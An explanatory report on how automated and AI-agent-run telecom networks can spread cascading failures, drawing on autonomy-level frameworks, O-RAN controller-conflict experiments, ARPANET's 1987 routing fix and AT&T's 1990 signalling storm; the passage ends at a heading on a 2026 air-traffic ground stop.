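# How AI-run networks could spread infrastructure failure: lessons from past outages

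## How AI-run networks work and how a failure spreads

An autonomous network is a telecommunications network whose software observes conditions, decides on changes and carries them out with little or no human approval. Operators of phone and internet networks have automated routine tasks for decades, and they now also use AI to help diagnose faults, tune antennas and restore service. Power companies, railways, banks and emergency call centres depend on these networks, so a fault that spreads through a network can disrupt their services too.

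Most network faults stay local. For example, when a digger cuts a cable, a few thousand people may lose service until a crew repairs it. In a cascading failure, the loss of one part overloads other parts or gives them false information, and they fail in turn. Software that reacts in seconds can stop a cascade before an engineer sees the alarm, but it can also spread one just as quickly, and automation without AI has already done both.

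### The parts of a network

A mobile network has four main parts. The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. Each base station serves one or more cells, which are the areas its antennas cover. Transport consists of the fibre cables, microwave links and routers that carry traffic between sites. The core is a set of servers that check subscribers' identities, set up calls and data sessions, and connect the network to the internet. Management software monitors the other three parts by collecting alarms and traffic counts, and sends them new settings.

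Management software can affect more of a network than any other part. A failed base station cuts off a neighbourhood, while a central management system can send a wrong instruction to every base station in a country. Operators usually divide management work the same way they divide the equipment, and the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson proposes to keep that division for AI. Its *Networks that reason and act* (2026) describes separate groups of AI programs for radio, core, transport, cloud systems and whole services. The division keeps each part small enough to manage, but *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), by the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators, warns that an improvement inside one part may disturb another part or the service as a whole.

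### One control loop, step by step

Much of this automation works as a control loop, in which software repeatedly measures a system, chooses an action and applies it. A simple example is a cell that lowers its power at night. Its radio draws electricity even when hardly anyone is using it, and after midnight a cell above an office district may serve almost nobody. The figures in this example are invented, but the sequence is realistic.

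At 1:00 the base station reports that phones are using 6% of the cell's capacity. This is below the software's 10% threshold, so the software checks that the neighbouring cells have spare capacity and then instructs the base station to halve its transmit power. The cell now covers less ground, so phones near its old edge connect to a neighbour instead. At 1:15 the software measures how many phones remain, how many connections dropped during the change, and how busy the neighbours have become. If those numbers are acceptable, it keeps the lower setting; otherwise it restores the old one. The cycle repeats until traffic picks up towards morning and the software raises the power again.

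Even this small loop is easy to get wrong, because the software's actions change the load it measures. By 1:15 the cell carries less traffic, partly because people have gone to bed and partly because the software has moved phones to neighbouring cells. A program that used only the cell's own load would respond to the fall from 6% to 4% by making another cut, and then another at 1:30. The check on dropped connections and on the neighbouring cells prevents this, provided the neighbours' figures are correct and arrive in time.

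A network runs many such loops at once, at different speeds. In the radio network, the NGMN Alliance distinguishes near-real-time loops, which act within 10 milliseconds to one second, from slower loops that set policy or plan over longer periods. The night-time loop is one of the slower ones. A slow loop may set the limits within which a fast one acts, while neighbouring cells run their own loops that respond to the results. Controllers can therefore work against each other even when each does its job correctly, as has happened between radio controllers.

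### Rules, learned controllers and AI agents

Very different kinds of program can make the decisions inside a loop. The oldest kind is a fixed rule, such as halving the power if load stays under 10% for three readings. Engineers can read such a rule and predict what it will do. Fixed rules suit repetitive tasks with clear boundaries, but when something happens that the rule's writers did not foresee, staff have to write another one.

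A learned controller replaces the threshold with a statistical model that engineers train on past records. It may learn that this cell empties at eleven on weekdays and fills up on Saturdays, so it lowers the power earlier and restores it before the crowd arrives. It will usually save more electricity than the rule. But nobody can tell how it will behave by reading it, and it may choose badly on a night unlike any in its training records, such as one with a street festival.

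An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools, such as commands to routers or cloud systems. The operator gives it an intent, which is a goal without a method, such as the NGMN Alliance's example of keeping the network's delay at 15 milliseconds. The agent then sets its own short-lived goals as conditions change. An agent told to save energy without harming service might look up the evening's traffic, get details of planned maintenance from another agent, and test a change on a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network). It might then use an existing rule or learned controller to make the adjustment.

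That last step is typical of current designs. The operators' alliance expects agents to direct existing automation more than replace it. Ericsson would leave tasks with strict real-time limits to dedicated systems, because a language model can take too long to respond when decisions must be made in milliseconds. An agent therefore tends to sit above the fast control loops and set their targets, so one bad decision can affect many loops.

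Agents also depend on one another's conclusions. The NGMN Alliance gives the example of a repair that begins with a customer's complaint. A supervising agent asks the radio network's agent to investigate, and the radio agent finds a probable cause but with limited confidence. The supervisor then asks the core network's agent, which may propose another cause and a conflicting repair, leaving the supervisor to resolve the conflict. This process can combine knowledge that used to sit in separate departments, but it can also lead one agent to act on another's mistaken diagnosis. Ericsson, which sells such systems, concedes that generative AI is prone to hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and does not always give the same output for the same input. It recommends an independent check on each proposed action before it is carried out on the live network.

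### The six levels of autonomy

The industry uses a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, to measure how much of this work has been handed over to software. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, maintains the scale. Its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides network operation into five activities, which closely match the steps of a control loop, and assigns each to people, software or both.

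| Level | Carrying out changes | Noticing conditions | Analysing causes | Deciding | Setting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1, assisted | both | both | people | people | people |
| 2, partial | software | both | both | people | people |
| 3, conditional | software | software | both | both | people |
| 4, high | software | software | software | software | both |
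| 5, full | software | software | software | software | software |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for safety because people stop sharing in the decision. In the night-time example, a Level 2 system would carry out a cut in power that an engineer had chosen. At Level 3, the engineer and the software would choose together. At Level 4, the engineer would state how much service quality to protect, and the software would pick the cells, the hour and the setting. People write the policies that the network follows up to Level 3, but at Level 4, according to TM Forum, AI generates the rules as well.

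A Level 4 grade applies to a particular job, not a whole network, so announcements of it are easy to misread. TM Forum's table limits Levels 1 to 4 to "select scenarios" and reserves "all scenarios" for Level 5. A scenario pairs one kind of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes a typical award. In June 2026 the Australian broadband company NBN Co, working with Ericsson, received the country's first Level 4 validation, for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. Ericsson claims that its agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, applies a fix and reverses it if necessary, with no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That qualifier leaves open how often events fall outside the standard flow and who is on duty when they do.

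TM Forum's design for Level 4 still involves people. For fault management, it sets a target of handling at least 90% of the defined types of case automatically, but requires manual review of certain repairs.

### Where operators stand in 2026

Most operators were at Level 2 or 3 in August 2026, according to the NGMN Alliance, and a TM Forum report from March 2026 puts them in the same range. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that in a survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

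Other surveys give both higher and lower figures. Fierce Network also cites a study by the consultancy Accenture that found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators reported already having a highly autonomous network. The chip maker NVIDIA, which sells hardware for this purpose, asked organizations to rate themselves, and its *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* puts 88% of them between Levels 1 and 3. Differences in scoring probably explain much of the variation. TM Forum judged its own evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level, and is revising it. Level 2 to 3 is a fair summary of the middle of the industry, but how many operators fall outside that range is quite uncertain.

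Single scenarios are becoming autonomous faster than whole networks. By June 2026 TM Forum had reported 40 validations for 17 operators, and it awarded more than 35 at its Bangkok conference in November, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). At the conference, TM Forum's leaders said Asian operators were setting the pace (Poulos, *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco*, 2026).

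Operators use AI agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, and their longer-term aim is to let agents make and execute decisions without people, according to Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026). Deutsche Telekom, the German operator, is among the further advanced. Its RAN Guardian agent monitors the mobile network and helps with troubleshooting, according to the company's announcement by Geelen. BTW Media adds that one component carries out recommendations after approval and keeps a record of what it did. The company claims that the agent identified 237,000 events during 2026 and cut the time to manage major ones from hours to about a minute. TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) repeats these figures from the operator. A newer system, MINDR, extends this approach from the radio network to the transport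 and core networks. It runs on Google's Gemini models, according to Deutsche Telekom, and reliance on a shared model is another possible weakness.

Deutsche Telekom is keeping human approval for critical changes as it expands its use of agents, according to Tomás (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. This seems to be the general practice: the research firm TeckNexus followed 50 operators and found that none had removed human reviewers from exception handling, Telecoms Tech News reports. Reviewers offer less protection when they have little time to examine a change, as when approval has to fit inside a one-minute process. T-Mobile's technology chief says the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. People could not have reviewed each adjustment, so at that volume they have to exercise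 control by setting limits beforehand.

Operators have serious reasons to automate further. They want lower costs and faster repairs, and TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* (autonomous networks) attributes the overwhelming majority of today's outages to human error during changes to the network. It gives no figure, but if the claim is even roughly right, software that makes routine changes correctly would prevent many failures. The remaining failures could be larger, though, because a faulty program can misconfigure every router it controls, while an engineer working by hand may misconfigure only one.

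Operators appear to be developing governance for AI about as fast as they deploy it. TM Forum reached this finding from a survey of 130 industry leaders that it conducted with IBM, partly to test whether companies were deploying AI faster than they could govern it. The leaders were assessing their own companies, which limits what the survey can prove. In presenting the results, TM Forum also cautioned that greater autonomy in networks could magnify the effects of an AI malfunction.

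### Three routes to a wide failure

In a feedback loop, a system's response changes the conditions it responds to next. Many feedback loops are harmless or useful, such as the one in a thermostat. They spread failure when each response makes the next one larger or moves the problem elsewhere. For example, a crowded mobile cell pushes phones onto its neighbour, which becomes crowded and pushes them back, and each exchange adds signalling work for both cells.

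A synchronized error occurs when many controllers take the same wrong action at about the same time. Each controller may be working properly but have the wrong instruction or data. For example, ten thousand cells might receive an incorrect clock setting and all lower their power at six in the evening.

A common-mode fault is one defect that disables several supposedly independent components because they share it. An operator may keep a main controller and a backup in different cities, on separate power supplies, and still lose both in the same second because they run the same software release, which crashes on a particular date.

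These routes often combine. If both controllers crash, thousands of cells may be left on outdated settings, which is a synchronized error. Phones may then crowd onto the remaining cells and start a feedback loop. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Slower or smaller reactions can calm a feedback loop, but they don't help when two controllers have the same bug.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

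Suppose ten servers share the work of a network's core. Each can handle 100 units of traffic and carries 85, so the total is 850. If one server fails, failover (the automatic transfer of work from a failed component to a working one) spreads its load over the other nine. Each then carries about 94 units (850 ÷ 9), and customers notice nothing.

If two of the ten servers fail, the other eight have to carry 850 ÷ 8, or about 106 units each, which is more than their capacity. If one of those fails, the remaining seven carry about 121 units each, then six carry 142, and each transfer makes the next failure more likely. The first two failures end up bringing down all ten servers, even though the failover worked as designed.

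In general, with *N* servers of capacity *C*, each carrying a load *L*, the loss of *k* servers leaves *NL* ÷ (*N* − *k*) on each survivor. The group holds as long as this stays at or below *C*, which works out to

*k* ≤ *N* × (1 − *L* ÷ *C*).

For ten servers at 85% the right-hand side is 1.5, so the group survives one loss and not two.

Using servers more efficiently reduces this margin. A load of 850 units needs nine working servers. With seventeen servers, each half idle at 50 units, eight can fail before the rest are overloaded. With twelve, each carrying about 71 units, three can fail. With ten, only one can fail. Nine servers, each carrying about 94 units, would score best on equipment use, but none could fail without overloading the rest.

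Saving energy and getting more from existing equipment are among the main reasons to automate, so AI controllers of every kind could end up removing spare capacity. A controller that learns from ordinary days and is scored on savings will switch off spare servers because they sit idle. That choice will be correct on nearly every day. The spares are needed only on the rare day when several machines fail together, and the training records may contain no such day.

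This example is simplified. Real servers slow down before they stop, and a well-designed system can refuse work it cannot handle. If the eight remaining servers turned away 50 of the 850 units, about 6% of the traffic would fail and the rest would go through. Automation can do this in time, which people often cannot. Real systems can also do worse than the example, because customers' devices tend to retry failed requests, which adds traffic when the servers are already overloaded.

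The formula also doesn't account for why the servers failed, and spare capacity helps only against some causes. If each of the ten servers has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail on the same day is about 0.4%. A few more servers would make it very rare for enough to fail together to bring down the system. But if the 1% chance comes from a single defect in software that all of them run, the chance of losing every server is 1% a day, whether there are ten, seventeen or a thousand.

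### The concern about interacting AI

Researchers who study groups of AI systems argue more generally that a collection of agents can fail in ways that testing each agent alone would not reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes many such dangers and the conditions that underlie them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) concentrates on harm that reaches a large part of society. Its central idea is emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and which nobody could deduce from any single part. The ten servers are a modest example, since inspecting one server would not reveal the cascade.

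The example closest to telecom in their study is an electricity grid in which many AI agents manage and trade power. They argue that a mistake in such a grid could cause a widespread blackout. They describe several patterns, including herding, in which trading agents all make the same move and destabilize the market, and another in which the combined reactions of different kinds of agents become chaotic. Herding resembles a synchronized error but needs no central instruction, because the agents choose the same action in response to the same signals or to each other.

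Darius and colleagues call their approach exploratory and say the field is at its beginning. They built their scenarios from existing research on intelligent systems to identify risks. Such scenarios can show that a mechanism is coherent and worth guarding against, but not how often it would occur or whether the agents now entering telecom networks are more prone to it than the rules they supplement. Most existing measurements come from outages in which much simpler programs interacted.

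## Controllers that react to each other: ARPANET routing and open radio networks

Some of the oldest measurements come from ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet. From 1979 its nodes, the computers that forwarded traffic, chose routes by measuring delay, using fixed rules and no AI. When traffic was heavy, the nodes crowded their traffic onto one line, then switched together to another, even though no equipment had failed. In *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, Khanna and Zinky (1989) explained the cause and described the fix they had designed at BBN Communications.

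### How ARPANET's routes oscillated

Each node measured how long packets (small blocks of data) took to pass through it and across each of its outgoing lines, and averaged the delay on each line over ten seconds. If an average differed enough from the last one the node had announced for that line, the node sent the new average to every other node. All the nodes then recalculated their routes, choosing the path with the lowest total delay to each destination.

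This works only if the delay measured before rerouting is a good guide to the delay afterward. On a quiet network it was, because queues were short and little traffic moved. But when a line on a busy network was reported as slow, the nodes moved away the traffic that had made it slow, so the reported delay was out of date as soon as they acted on it.

Khanna and Zinky give the example of two regions joined by two equal lines, A and B. If most of the traffic is on A, a queue builds up there and A's reported delay rises far above B's. Every node then moves its traffic to B at the same time. At the next measurement B is crowded and A is nearly empty, so the traffic moves back, and the cycle continues until demand falls. At any moment one line is almost idle, so only half the capacity between the regions is in use.

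The reported delays could also vary too widely. A busy slow line could report 127 times the delay of a quiet fast one, so a node might send traffic through more than a hundred other lines to avoid a single crowded one. There was no limit on how much a line's reported delay could change between announcements. The nodes acted together because their software gave announcements high priority, and each swing produced more announcements, which used up line capacity and processor time when the network had the least to spare.

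### The 1987 repair

The repair, installed in July 1987, changed the cost reported for each line but not how routes were calculated. Khanna and Zinky expressed this cost in hops, where one hop is the cost of crossing an idle line. For a standard land line of 56 kilobits per second, the cost stayed at one hop until the line was half full and then rose to at most three. A full line could therefore push traffic onto a detour at most two lines longer.

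The cost could also change by only a little more than half a hop per announcement, and the software averaged new measurements with earlier ones. A line that came into service started at its highest cost, so traffic moved onto it gradually.

Khanna and Zinky modelled an average ARPANET line to show how much difference the limits made. With traffic at 75% of the line's capacity, the old method would count the line as four hops and move more than 90% of that traffic to other routes. The new method would count it as two hops and move less than 30%, over slightly longer paths.

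Between May and August 1987, the average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, even though traffic grew by 13%. The shortest available paths also became 18% shorter over those months, which could explain part of the improvement. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of it to steadier routing, and a sharp drop in discarded packets right after the installation supports their explanation.

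The new method no longer guaranteed the fastest path, and the nodes still rerouted at the same time. Staggering the rerouting would have required extensive changes, because each packet carried only its destination, and nodes using different link metrics could have sent it in a loop.

### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

A simplified version of lines A and B shows how the size of a reaction decides whether it calms the system. Let *x* be the share of traffic on the first line, and let the delay on each line rise with its load at slope *s*. The first line is then slower than the second by *s*(2*x* − 1). A controller moves traffic towards the faster line in proportion to this difference, and the constant of proportion, *k*, is its gain. After one step the share is

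*x*′ = *x* − *ks*(2*x* − 1).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

*x*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*ks*)(*x* − ½).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − 2*ks*. The distance shrinks as long as *ks* is between 0 and 1. If *ks* is between ½ and 1, the controller overshoots, but by less each time. If *ks* is above 1, each overshoot is larger than the last.

If a second controller with the same gain reads the same measurement and does not adjust for the first, both corrections apply. Then *x*′ = *x* − 2*ks*(2*x* − 1), and each step multiplies the distance by 1 − 4*ks*. The pair settles only if *ks* is below ½. With *ks* = 0.7 and 60% of the traffic starting on the first line, the shares change as follows.

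| Step | One controller | Two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 46% | 32% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 49.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 100% |

At the third step, the formula gives the pair a share below zero, so the first line empties. After that, all the traffic switches from one line to the other at every step, as in ARPANET. Testing either controller alone would not have revealed any problem.

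The slope *s* also changes with load. In the simple queueing model that Khanna and Zinky used, delay is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of the line in use, so the slope is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *u*)². That expression equals 4 when the line is half full and 100 when it is 90% full, so a gain that is safe at midnight can be far too high during the evening peak.

Lowering the gain would steady the pair. Having the controllers take turns, with a new measurement after each change, would also steady it, because every step would then multiply the distance by −0.4. Capping each change at five percentage points of traffic per controller would limit the swings to ten points but not stop them. ARPANET's half-hop limit worked similarly. Khanna and Zinky expected routes to oscillate at times, but within bounds that kept the lines usable.

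### Separate applications on the same cells

Different companies may write the controllers in a mobile network. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, suppliers and researchers, specifies open radio access networks, in which an operator can combine products from several vendors. Its designs include platforms that run separate control applications, called xApps if they run near-real-time control loops and rApps if they run slower ones. Some follow fixed rules and others use learned models.

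An operator may run many of these apps at once. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, cites plans for control platforms with "potentially hundreds of xApps" and an industry count of more than 50 vendors building xApps and rApps.

An energy saver and a load balancer are a typical pair. The energy saver lowers the power of underused cells, as in the night-time example, or switches them off. The load balancer moves phones out of crowded cells, usually by changing an offset, which is a number that the network adds to a cell's measured signal when it decides where a phone should connect. The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict between such applications:

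- In a direct conflict, both change the same setting. The balancer might raise a cell's transmit power to attract phones from a busy neighbour while the energy saver lowers it.
- In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same result. The energy saver lowers the power and the balancer raises the offset, and both changes alter how many phones the cell serves.
- In an implicit conflict, the connection is hidden. The energy saver switches off a cell, and some of its phones connect to a distant one. Their signals are weak there, so each takes up more capacity than usual, and the balancer has to deal with a load that its model does not explain.

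The boundary between the last two is blurred. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) separates them by whether engineers can observe the dependency, while *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticizes the official definitions as unclear on this point. Software can find a direct conflict by comparing two requests, but an implicit one may show up only when service gets worse.

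An energy saver and a load balancer can also fall into a cycle like ARPANET's. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) describes a case with two cells. The balancer moves phones out of one cell, and its load falls below the threshold at which the energy saver switches cells off. The switch-off overloads the other cell, and the rules then alternate between the two states, even though a balanced setting would serve everyone adequately. More data of the same kind may not help, because the team's earlier work proved that identical measurements before a switch-off can be followed by different service afterwards.

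### What experiments have measured

The evidence from live radio equipment is small in scale but clear. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested two xApps on one cell and three phones, with real radio transmission, in a laboratory near Washington. Every ten seconds, the xApps reset how the cell divided its capacity between a priority group of phones and an ordinary group. Both used simple formulas, not AI. One always split the capacity evenly, and the other gave the priority group more as its share of the phones grew.

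With one phone in each group, the two formulas gave the same split. When a third phone joined the priority group, one formula gave that group 50% of the capacity and the other gave it about 58%. This small difference was enough to make download speeds unstable. In one run, a phone's speed repeatedly more than doubled and then fell back.

Sultana and colleagues compared ten such runs with ten in which the platform always rejected the even split. Download speed varied less with this rule. Its standard deviation averaged 0.65 megabits per second, down 78% from 2.96, and every run with the rule was steadier than every run without it. But the experiment covered only a direct conflict, the easiest kind to detect.

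When two applications conflict, both can miss their goals. Brach del Prever and colleagues paired an energy saver with an application that tries to maximize data speed on Colosseum, an emulator that links real radio hardware by cable and imitates the radio conditions of a city. Together, the two applications delivered about half the speed of the speed-maximizing one alone, yet used more radio capacity than the energy saver alone. Both were again simple programs that drew their settings at random around different averages. The team also tested three applications that were trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score) and shared a goal. The conflicts between those were generally small.

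*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a larger test, with 13 base stations and 117 devices, but it was run entirely in simulation. A coverage application requested more transmit power for phones with weak signals, while an energy-saving application requested less. The researchers first let every request through, then always favoured the coverage application, and finally tried their own method, which sorts conflicts by predicted harm.

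| Policy | Data speed (Mbit/s) | Energy used (joules) | Signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests allowed | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage always first | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Sorted by predicted harm | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

The sorting method predicts the weakest phone's signal after the change, with a margin of 3.36 decibels either way based on past prediction errors. If the signal would stay above the limit even with the worst expected error, both requests go ahead. If it would fall below the limit even with the most favorable error, the software reduces or blocks the power cut. If the signal could land on either side of the limit, the software delays the cut for up to two half-second cycles to see whether the problem passes.

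The method gave the best result in every column, but the signal was still below the limit at more than half of the decisions. In 30 cases, even cancelling every power cut could not bring it back up to the limit. The main claim, 30% fewer interventions, also holds only if delayed requests don't count as interventions. In the run the paper describes in detail, the software let only 19 of 400 conflicts through unchanged.

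All three experiments measured worse service within a small area, and none showed a failure spreading across a network. Well-matched applications can also work together. In *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024), an energy saver coordinated with an application that steers traffic, and cut energy use on the cells' extra capacity by about 25% while accessibility stayed at 99.999%. In the design in *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026), the steering application moves phones out of a cell before the cell switches off. The design also uses separate conditions for switching cells off and on, and limits how often they switch. This coordination is harder to arrange when the suppliers have never tested their products together.

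### Priority rules and learned coordination

A fixed priority rule is quick and predictable, but the software has to recognize a conflict before it can apply the rule. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2025) points out that existing methods assume engineers already know all the conflicts, which is not always true.

A fixed priority order also overrides the lower-priority application when that application's action would have been better. The right order may depend on what the operator values. In a simulation in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023), favouring an application that manages handovers (transfers of a phone between cells) improved most measures of service, while favouring the load balancer significantly reduced blocked calls. Choosing a fixed order is even harder when applications keep learning. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues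 warn that independent learning agents can settle into unstable patterns that static priorities cannot resolve.

Operators can also look for conflicts before they deploy applications. The PACIFISTA system runs each application separately in a test environment, records its choices and their effects, and estimates how badly any two would clash. The operator then decides how much conflict to accept. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates hold only for the conditions tested. For example, an application that saves energy and one that maximizes speed may behave alike when demand is low but clash when it rises.

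Learned coordination can adapt to such changes. Ko and colleagues trained an energy saver and a load balancer together in simulation and gave the energy saver an adjustable penalty, λ, for poor service. During operation, software measures *V*, the share of phones with poor service, compares it with the operator's target *V*\*, and updates the penalty:

λ′ = λ × exp(α(*V* − *V*\*) ÷ *V*\*).

The constant α sets how fast the penalty reacts. If the target is 2% and the measured share is 4%, an α of 0.1 raises the penalty by about 10.5%, and the energy saver tends to put fewer cells to sleep. If service is better than the target, the penalty falls and more cells can sleep. Two limits restrain this reaction, much as ARPANET's limits did: upper and lower bounds on the penalty, and a minimum time between switching a cell on and off.

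The team's earlier method needed separate training for each service requirement, and changing the load balancer could push service below the required level. The new method kept average service within half a percentage point of the target in all 20 pairings of separately trained applications, without retraining. But the paired applications had trained under the same traffic load, and the operator had to aim for slightly better service than required to keep every pairing within its limit. The target is also a long-run average, so service could be very poor for a short period and still meet it.

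Language models are also starting to do this work. In *xTRUCE* (2026), four agents, each run by a language model or a script, can only propose actions for goals such as saving energy or balancing load. A separate arbiter decides which actions reach the network. This prevents the agents from directly overriding one another, but the result then depends on how accurately the arbiter models the network.

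### Why separate checks are not enough

O-RAN's specifications already require developers to train and validate applications offline before deployment, but Cinemre (2025) notes that the applications can still conflict in operation. TM Forum's autonomy grades are similarly limited because each covers a single scenario.

In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) argue more generally that checking every controller separately does not assure the combination. A check establishes that a controller's decision is acceptable under certain conditions, such as low traffic and enough spare capacity, but other controllers can change those conditions. A decision that was valid when the software checked it may therefore be invalid when the network carries it out, even if no controller has made a mistake.

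They illustrate this with a hypothetical radio network. An energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, a band of radio capacity, because traffic is low. A second controller then predicts a surge that will require the same carrier. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they could leave the network short of capacity when demand rises.

They propose a layer of software between the controllers and the network, an idea related to runtime safety controllers in other autonomous systems. Each decision would carry a record of the conditions it depends on. The layer would recheck those conditions just before the action, and could then accept, modify, delay or reject the action, or reverse it afterwards. In the example, the layer would lower the carrier's power instead of switching the carrier off.

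The gain calculation supports their argument and suggests that even testing every pair of controllers would not be enough. With *n* identical controllers acting together, the system settles only if *nks* is below 1. At *ks* = 0.4, one controller is stable and so is any pair, but three together are not. Testing pairs is already a large task, because *N* controllers form *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, or 4,950 for a hundred applications. Belter and Głąbowski would reduce the work by examining only controllers that share resources or conditions. That requires knowing what the controllers share, and implicit conflicts are hard to manage because this is difficult to know.

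The layer would also have to work quickly, because making a decision, checking it and carrying it out must all fit within one cycle of the control loop, which for a fast xApp may be 10 milliseconds. It would need a list of what each decision depends on, and a learned model does not supply a complete one. Belter and Głąbowski propose assembling this list from operators' rules, the network's state at the time of the decision and the controller's past behaviour, but they accept that it may be incomplete. They have not tested the layer, and write that its speed and ability to scale "must be established experimentally".

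## Message storms: AT&T in 1990 and US air traffic control in 2026

Machines on a network constantly exchange short messages about their condition, for example to report a restart or request a connection. In a message storm, these routine messages multiply until they disable equipment that was working properly. ARPANET had a mild form of this, because each swing in its routes produced more announcements. Much worse storms blocked about half of AT&T's long-distance calls in January 1990 and stopped airliners from taking off across the United States in November 2026. Ordinary automation sent the messages in both cases. Neither AT&T nor the officials investigating the ground stop have attributed the failure to AI, although AI's role in the November 2026 outages is disputed.

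### How one switch reset the others

AT&T routed long-distance calls through 114 large switches, which set up calls by exchanging messages over a separate signalling network. In mid-December 1989, according to BTW Media, the company loaded new software onto all 114 switches to give them faster access to backup signalling. The software ran for about a month before the failure.

On the afternoon of 15 January, a piece of equipment that connected the New York switch to its trunk lines developed a fault. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reprints the explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave the magazine *Telephony*. The switch ran a reset that took four to six seconds, during which it accepted no new calls. When it came back, it began sending out messages for the calls that had piled up. The other switches registered from these messages that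 New York was working again and updated their records.

A second message from New York arrived during the brief update and set off a defect in the receiving switch. The switch overwrote some of its data, detected the damage and reset itself. When it recovered a few seconds later, it sent out its backlog of calls, which put other switches at risk of the same failure.

Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that many of the switches were soon essentially frozen. About half of long-distance calls failed for much of that afternoon and night. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a later account, gives a figure of more than 50 million blocked calls in nine hours.

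### The misplaced instruction

The defect was a single line in a program written in C. The program sorted incoming messages by type and followed a list of steps for each type. One step checked whether the switch was free to record that the sender was back in service. If the switch was busy, the program was supposed to skip the recording and continue down the list.

The programmer used the instruction "break" to do this, apparently thinking that it would end only the check. In C, it ends the whole list of steps. The program therefore also skipped the step that prepared the message's contents, and when it tried to use the unprepared contents, it overwrote other data.

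AT&T had tested the software rigorously, but *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash* concludes that the tests never ran this line, since testers would have noticed the result if they had. The document promotes a software-testing tool, so its publisher had an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because the line ran only when two messages arrived almost together.

Each switch also had a duplicate signalling processor, which gave little protection. BTW Media explains that after one processor reset, the other could receive the same pattern of messages at the same vulnerable moment. Both processors had the same defect, so this was a common-mode fault.

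### Why the storm outlived its cause

The New York switch finished its first reset within seconds, but the storm lasted nine hours. Engineers use the term "metastable failure" for an overload that sustains itself after its original cause is gone. A rough calculation shows why the storm could continue and why less traffic would end it.

Suppose that a recovering switch sends messages to all 113 others, at a rate of *r* messages a second to each. After the first message, each receiving switch is vulnerable for *w* seconds. The chance that a second message arrives in that time is about *rw*, as long as this is small, so one recovery causes about

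*R* = 113 × *r* × *w*

further resets. If *R* is above 1, each reset causes more than one other on average, and the storm grows. If *R* is below 1, it dies out. With a vulnerable period of a hundredth of a second and one message a second, *R* is about 1.1. At half that rate, it is about 0.6. The rates are invented, but they show how a small change in traffic can decide the outcome. The backlog made matters worse, because a switch sent messages fastest just after a reset.

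Engineers stabilised the network late that evening by reducing the load of signalling messages, which left longer gaps between them, so fewer arrived at the wrong moment. Disconnecting the New York switch would not have been enough by then, because any recovering switch could reset the others. Once the network was stable, AT&T went back to its earlier software.

AT&T had upgraded every switch. If only half of the other switches had been running the new software, *R* would have been half as large by the same formula. The defect caused no such collapse for a month, so a trial lasting a few weeks might not have revealed it, but the switches still on the old software would not have reset.

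After further disruptions at two regional phone companies in June 1991, the Federal Communications Commission prepared to ask companies for safeguards to keep a failure in one part of a network from spreading to others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

AT&T had another message storm on 13 April 1998, this time on a data network used by banks and credit card centres. According to *Frame relay outage causes disruption in AT&T network*, it started during an upgrade to a switch that served no customers but was still connected to the network. A command in the upgrade procedure triggered software flaws, and the switch began to loop and flood the other switches with false signals. Customers lost service for 6 to 26 hours. AT&T's monitoring software also failed to identify the storm, a problem that recurred in 2026.

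### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

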